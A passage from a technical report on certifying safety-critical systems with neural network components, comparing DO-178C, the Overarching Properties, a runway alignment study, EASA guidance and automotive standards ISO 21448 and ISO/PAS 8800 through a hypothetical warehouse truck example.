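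After retraining, the proofs are the easiest evidence to replace and the trips are the hardest. A developer who retrains the network every month never gets near 300,000 trips with a single version. Zhao and colleagues mention an extension of conservative Bayesian inference to changing failure rates, which might let some evidence from earlier versions count toward the current one, but they describe it as ongoing research.

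Credit for the fallback controller does carry over to the new network, though there may be little of it. If the fallback acted on 30 of the old network's 300,000 trips and stopped the truck every time, the reviewer has 30 tests of the fallback. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is below about 10%, which is a weak result for so many trips. Deliberate tests of the spring brake add more evidence at much lower cost.

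The developers can also compare the two networks directly by using a verifier to calculate the largest difference between their commands over the whole range of distances and speeds. If the difference is small, the old network's record is more relevant. They can also run the new network in shadow mode, where it receives the sensor readings and they record its commands while the old network drives. This reveals disagreements without risk, but it tests only open-loop behaviour, because the new network's commands never move the truck and so its errors cannot build up from one command to the next.

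### Linking monitors to the diagram

Someone has to update the safety argument to reflect all these changes. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues trace the idea of a dynamic safety case, which is kept up to date with operational data, to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli. Updating safety arguments is still largely manual, costly and prone to error, according to a survey cited in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). That paper proposes a continuous assurance framework that covers the time before release, operation, and later changes.

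Before release, developers attach machine-readable tags to the goals in the GSN diagram. A tag can specify the monitor that watches a goal's assumption, the lowest acceptable confidence score (0.95, for example), or the estimated cost of producing the evidence again. During operation, a monitor that detects a violation marks its goal as reopened and attaches the log. The same happens if the confidence score falls below its limit.

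When someone changes the system, an impact analysis follows the links from the changed parts to the goals and classifies each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain. The developers then rank the goals that need new support by safety and cost. They also decide whether each one needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

For the truck, a failed brake test would reopen the goals that depend on full braking. Retraining would invalidate Goal 2.1 until the proofs succeed again and make Goal 5 uncertain, but the goal about the spring brake would stay valid. The near miss with the reversing truck is harder to handle because none of the monitors checks whether the obstacle is moving, so someone has to work out what happened before the event can be linked to Context 2.

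Abeywickrama and colleagues present a case study of a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A conventional safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it when radiation passes a higher one. The team used the model checker FDR4 to prove that this controller, which has 209 states in the model, never gets stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way. They also modelled the mission as a Markov chain in PRISM to calculate, for example, the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

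Their software tool reruns PRISM whenever someone saves the properties file, and rebuilds the corresponding GSN argument from the results. The rest of the framework remains a proposal. The team inserted the tags and linked the FDR4 results by hand, and left runtime monitoring and the handling of later changes to future work. The robot has no learned component, so the study does not test how the framework handles retraining.

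The generated argument has a goal for each property in the file, but no goal claims that these are the right properties or that the formulas express them correctly. One property is supposed to guarantee that a radiation warning always makes the robot slow down. As printed, its formula requires only that the robot is certain to be in slow mode during a warning at least once. A robot that ignored its first warning and obeyed its second could satisfy the formula, and the tool would copy the formula into the safety case each time someone saved the file.

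## Meeting certification rules that presume complete requirements

The truck's argument allows for possible gaps in its requirements and focuses on limiting the harm they can do. Developers who submitted such an argument for aircraft software would have to meet rules written for programs whose behaviour follows entirely from their requirements. Newer rules for aircraft and cars are more flexible about learned components but require other evidence.

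### How DO-178C finds a missing requirement

DO-178C grades aircraft software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes how, at the higher levels, developers turn system requirements into high-level requirements, which define what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. Trace data link every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), engineers generated code from a model and recorded the low-level requirement behind each manual change. A software tool then displayed the links from the system requirements down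 to individual functions.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. According to Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the most critical software has to achieve modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the truck's monitor applies the spring brake if the distance is at most D(v) or the sensor returns no number. Three tests are enough for this decision, one in which neither condition holds and one for each condition holding alone. Together they show that either condition can trigger the brake by itself.

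Measuring coverage can reveal a missing requirement. If a programmer added a line that releases the brake within 0.3 m of a rack, so that the truck can pick up a pallet, no test written from the requirements would run it. The developers would have to delete the line or write a requirement for it. If the new requirement does not trace to a higher one, DO-178C calls it a derived requirement, and the safety assessors have to review it.

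Engineers learn almost nothing about the truck's network from coverage. The network's program is a loop with a few branches, one that replaces negative totals with zero and two that clip the result. Three inputs would normally run every branch, one whose result the program clips at -4, one whose result it clips at +2 and one whose result it leaves unchanged. Coverage then reaches 100%, but the engineers still don't know what the truck does at 14 m and 10 m/s. If the network tends to accelerate at 12 m, that tendency is in the weights and adds no code for coverage to measure.

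*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem to a statistical link between requirements and implementation, citing CoDANN II, a report on neural networks in aviation. It also argues that neural networks violate DO-178C's assumption that the same input always produces the same output. The truck's network does not violate this assumption, but it has no low-level requirements to trace.

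Goodloe calls the missing element an actionable specification, a statement precise enough for engineers to deduce which behaviour is wrong. Gigabytes of bird photographs, for example, are not an actionable specification of a hummingbird. He recommends using machine learning where actionable specifications exist, as in aircraft collision avoidance, or where engineers can write one that keeps the surrounding system safe. The truck's braking rule is such a specification.

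Goodloe also discusses proposals to license learned systems the way authorities license human operators. Nobody writes complete requirements for a pilot either. But a licence often requires a minimum age and a long apprenticeship as well as an exam, and researchers do not understand what this experience contributes well enough to reproduce it in a machine.

### The Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties are an alternative to this chain that grew out of a workshop held by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them for NASA. A product deserves approval if it has three properties:

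- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need.
- Correctness: the product does what the record requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

Correctness requires the finished product to match the top-level record. Developers who use intermediate levels must show that these agree too, but the levels are optional, so a network without low-level requirements can qualify.

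A missing requirement affects each property differently. The truck's original requirements, R1 and R2, left a gap between 20 m and 10 m, so a truck built to them lacks Intent. A network that keeps top speed through the gap and crashes still has Correctness, because it meets both requirements, but it lacks Innocuity, because neither requirement specifies this behaviour.

The near miss with the reversing truck is a harder case because all three properties, read literally, held when it happened. The network and the monitor both did what the record required, so Correctness held and no extra behaviour violated Innocuity. The record also covered every expressed need, since nobody had expressed a need to allow for moving obstacles.

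Holloway reports that nobody has yet described a product that has the properties but should not be approved, though he acknowledges that this does not prove the properties sufficient. The properties assume that stakeholders know enough to express what they need, so the reversing truck is not quite a counterexample. Applicants must state this assumption but need not justify it, as with assumption A1.1 in AMLAS.

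Holloway stresses that the properties would supplement DO-178C, not replace it, and that his explanation is not official guidance. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the properties too abstract to serve as a complete certification method until someone refines them for a type of product.

### The runway alignment study

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) refine the properties for neural networks in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The researchers, from General Electric companies, wrote the study for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. An earlier phase examined a system whose failure would have only minor consequences. For this phase, they devised a hypothetical system and assumed that it belongs to design assurance level (DAL) A.

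The system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. Cameras on the nose and both wings each send images to a separate perception unit. Each unit contains a filter that rejects unusual images and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to a conventional autopilot. A human can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions.

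The network has four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units and takes images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Its developers trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator, in which a Cessna taxied along one runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. Its mean squared error on the test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. All the images came from a camera on the right wing, although the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and the left wing.

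The researchers classified every failure condition they identified as catastrophic.

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole system | loss of steering; incorrect steering |
| Perception units | no position data from any unit; misleading data from the units combined |
| Network | wrong estimates because of noise or distortion missing from the training data; no estimate because the filter rejects an unfamiliar image |

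They then wrote one example requirement for each level of the design and one for the flight management system:

- System requirement: the perception unit computes the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line during approach and landing.
- High-level requirement: the network computes this angle when it receives a filtered image.
- Low-level requirement: the training data include all known non-adversarial variations in the input that can affect the output.
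- Requirement on the flight management system: it announces a failure when all three units disagree for 10 cycles in a row.

The low-level requirement applies to the training data instead of the network's calculations. The researchers added it as a derived requirement to prevent wrong estimates. An assessor can inspect the data against it, but meeting it does not guarantee that any particular estimate is correct.

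These examples are incomplete. They don't specify how accurate the angle must be, so the error at night violates none of them, and they omit the sideways position. The last requirement has a more serious gap. If two units make the same mistake at night, they agree, and the flight management system announces nothing. If all three disagree, the announcement prevents misleading data but leaves no usable data, which the study also classifies as catastrophic. Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple illustration and their list of failure conditions as not exhaustive.

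### The three arguments and their assumptions

The study's main result is a template with one argument for each property. Under the Intent argument, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. The training data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples.

The Correctness argument concerns training and verification. Assessors test the component on data that the developers did not use, so they cannot tune the network to pass. The assessors run the test once after training and again on the target computer or a suitable substitute.

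Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for, because nobody can identify which parts of a network are not needed to meet any requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore argue by contradiction. The safety assessment must identify every failure condition of the component, and a requirement on the component or on a later part of the system must mitigate each one. If both premises hold, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact. The failure conditions include wrong estimates for ordinary images, which they consider acceptable behaviour for a network in itself but dangerous to the aircraft.

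This argument doesn't require dividing the network into parts, but it depends on a complete list of failure conditions. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete in real-world environments. Their premise therefore has the same weakness as the claim that the truck's developers have found every threat.

The template also depends on several assumptions:

- The network learns from labelled examples before release and does not change afterwards.
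- The Overarching Properties cover only the network and its filter, while existing standards such as DO-178C may cover everything else.
- Every image goes through the same preparation in training, testing and operation, and somebody verifies this preparation separately.
- Somebody also verifies separately that the flight management system meets the requirements placed on it.
- All three arguments refer to the same operating conditions and the same safety assessment.

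The study specifies what an applicant must show but doesn't provide the evidence. It leaves open how the filter should recognise unusual images, how to test whether data represent a complex environment, and how to express a network's probability of failure.

### What changes when the network gives the commands

In the runway system, the network only estimates the aircraft's position. Each simulated image has a true position, so testers can measure the error. The truck's network chooses an acceleration, and at 30 m and 6 m/s many accelerations are acceptable. Testing against labelled examples would penalise acceptable commands that differ from the recorded ones. The Correctness argument would instead need a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable commands, or tests of whole trips.

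If the truck's network were trained with reinforcement learning, the low-level requirement would have to constrain the simulator and the reward. Independent test data would then require a separately built simulator with its own assumptions about the brakes.

The network's commands also determine which states it encounters, so test data gathered with one version may not represent the states the next version will encounter. A perception network has this problem less directly, because its estimates affect the aircraft's path only through a separate autopilot.

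Filtering and voting would also have to change. The runway system can ignore one unit's image and use the other two units' estimates, but if a filter rejects the truck's only input, something still has to command the brakes. Comparing three controllers is also less informative than comparing three position estimates, because different commands can all be correct. Run time assurance suits a neural network controller better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) includes a run time assurance switch in its design and applies the Overarching Properties to the learned controller.

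Other parts of the argument are easier because the truck has few inputs. Its developers can define an unusual input as a distance or speed outside the proved range, and they can support Correctness with the 20 proofs instead of a sample of tests. Goals 2.2 and 2.3, which cover the sufficiency and consistency of the braking rule, support part of Intent. Goals 3 and 4 support Innocuity, and the monitor in Goal 4 does not need a complete list of failures.

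### Aviation guidance for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper for systems at its lowest level of autonomy in December 2021 and proposed an extension to the next level in February 2023 (*A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation*, 2025). The second issue of the concept paper appeared in March 2024 (*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, 2025). EASA planned guidance for fully autonomous systems for 2028, so the second issue does not cover the runway system without human override.

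EASA's concept paper adds objectives for the data, the learning process and the implementation. Objective LM-04 calls for a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how far performance may fall on inputs outside the training data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that EASA acknowledges the available statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

The same paper proposes a way around this for networks that imitate a table of approved outputs. Engineers run the network on every entry in the table and store each deviation so they can correct it. The paper claims a generalisation gap of exactly zero, which is sound for a fixed network that receives only inputs from the table. The truck's distances and speeds, rounded to 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, would give only 50,601 combinations. The method can prove that a network matches a complete specification, but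 it needs an approved output for every combination, and the truck's requirements leave many states open.

Industry groups are writing a joint standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the US-based body SAE calls ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) reports that the standard was still in development in September 2025 and predicts that regulators will accept it as a way to show compliance with their rules. The standard describes development as a W, in which the first V covers the design and validation of the model and the second covers its implementation and verification on the target hardware. For the truck, the second V would include checking a version with weights rounded to 8 bits. The standard builds on DO-178C and on DO-254, the equivalent guideline for hardware. This structure gives evidence about learning a place between the requirements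 and the code, but the requirements at the top must still be correct.

### Standards for road vehicles

The car industry has treated incomplete specifications more directly. ISO 26262, its main functional safety standard, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, an area called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). These hazards include dangerous behaviour caused by an insufficient specification, such as an incomplete one, when a triggering condition occurs. In the truck's near miss, the specification was insufficient because it assumed that obstacles stand still, and the other truck's motion was the triggering condition.

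*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* compares SOTIF to Innocuity, one of the Overarching Properties. The comparison holds for behaviour that was not required, but SOTIF also covers a vehicle that meets an inadequate specification, which is a failure of Intent under the Overarching Properties.

ISO 21448 lets developers argue that a vehicle is safe without proving that its specification is complete. They analyse the scenarios they know to be dangerous and improve the design or restrict the vehicle's use. They then test and drive the vehicle to find unknown dangerous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep monitoring it after release. The truck's Goal 5, which limits collisions from unlisted causes, is also a claim about remaining risk.

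ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar ideas to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. Under ISO 21448, developers ask whether the truck should assume standing obstacles at all. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they also ask about the network, such as whether its safety requirements and training data cover an obstacle 6 m away when the truck is travelling at 9 m/s. They have to analyse the data for gaps, add safeguards around the component and present the evidence in an assurance argument.

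| Document | Does it accept incomplete requirements? | Evidence it asks for in return |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | No, developers must add the missing requirement | none |
| Overarching Properties | Not in the record of needs, but intermediate levels are optional | arguments for Intent, Correctness and Innocuity |
| Runway alignment study | Not in Intent, but it expects some wrong outputs | independent test data, safety assessment, safeguards in later components |
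| EASA's concept paper | Only between the top-level requirements and the weights | representative data, bounds on generalisation, tests on the target hardware |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (in development in September 2025) | Apparently the same as EASA | validation of the model, verification on the target hardware |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, as a risk to reduce | scenario analysis, testing for unknown dangers, monitoring after release |
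| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, for AI components | analysis of the data, safeguards, assurance argument, monitoring after release |

An applicant could therefore present Goal 5 under ISO 21448 almost unchanged, if the trips supporting it are representative. An aviation applicant would also have to argue that the braking rule completely records what the truck needs to do.
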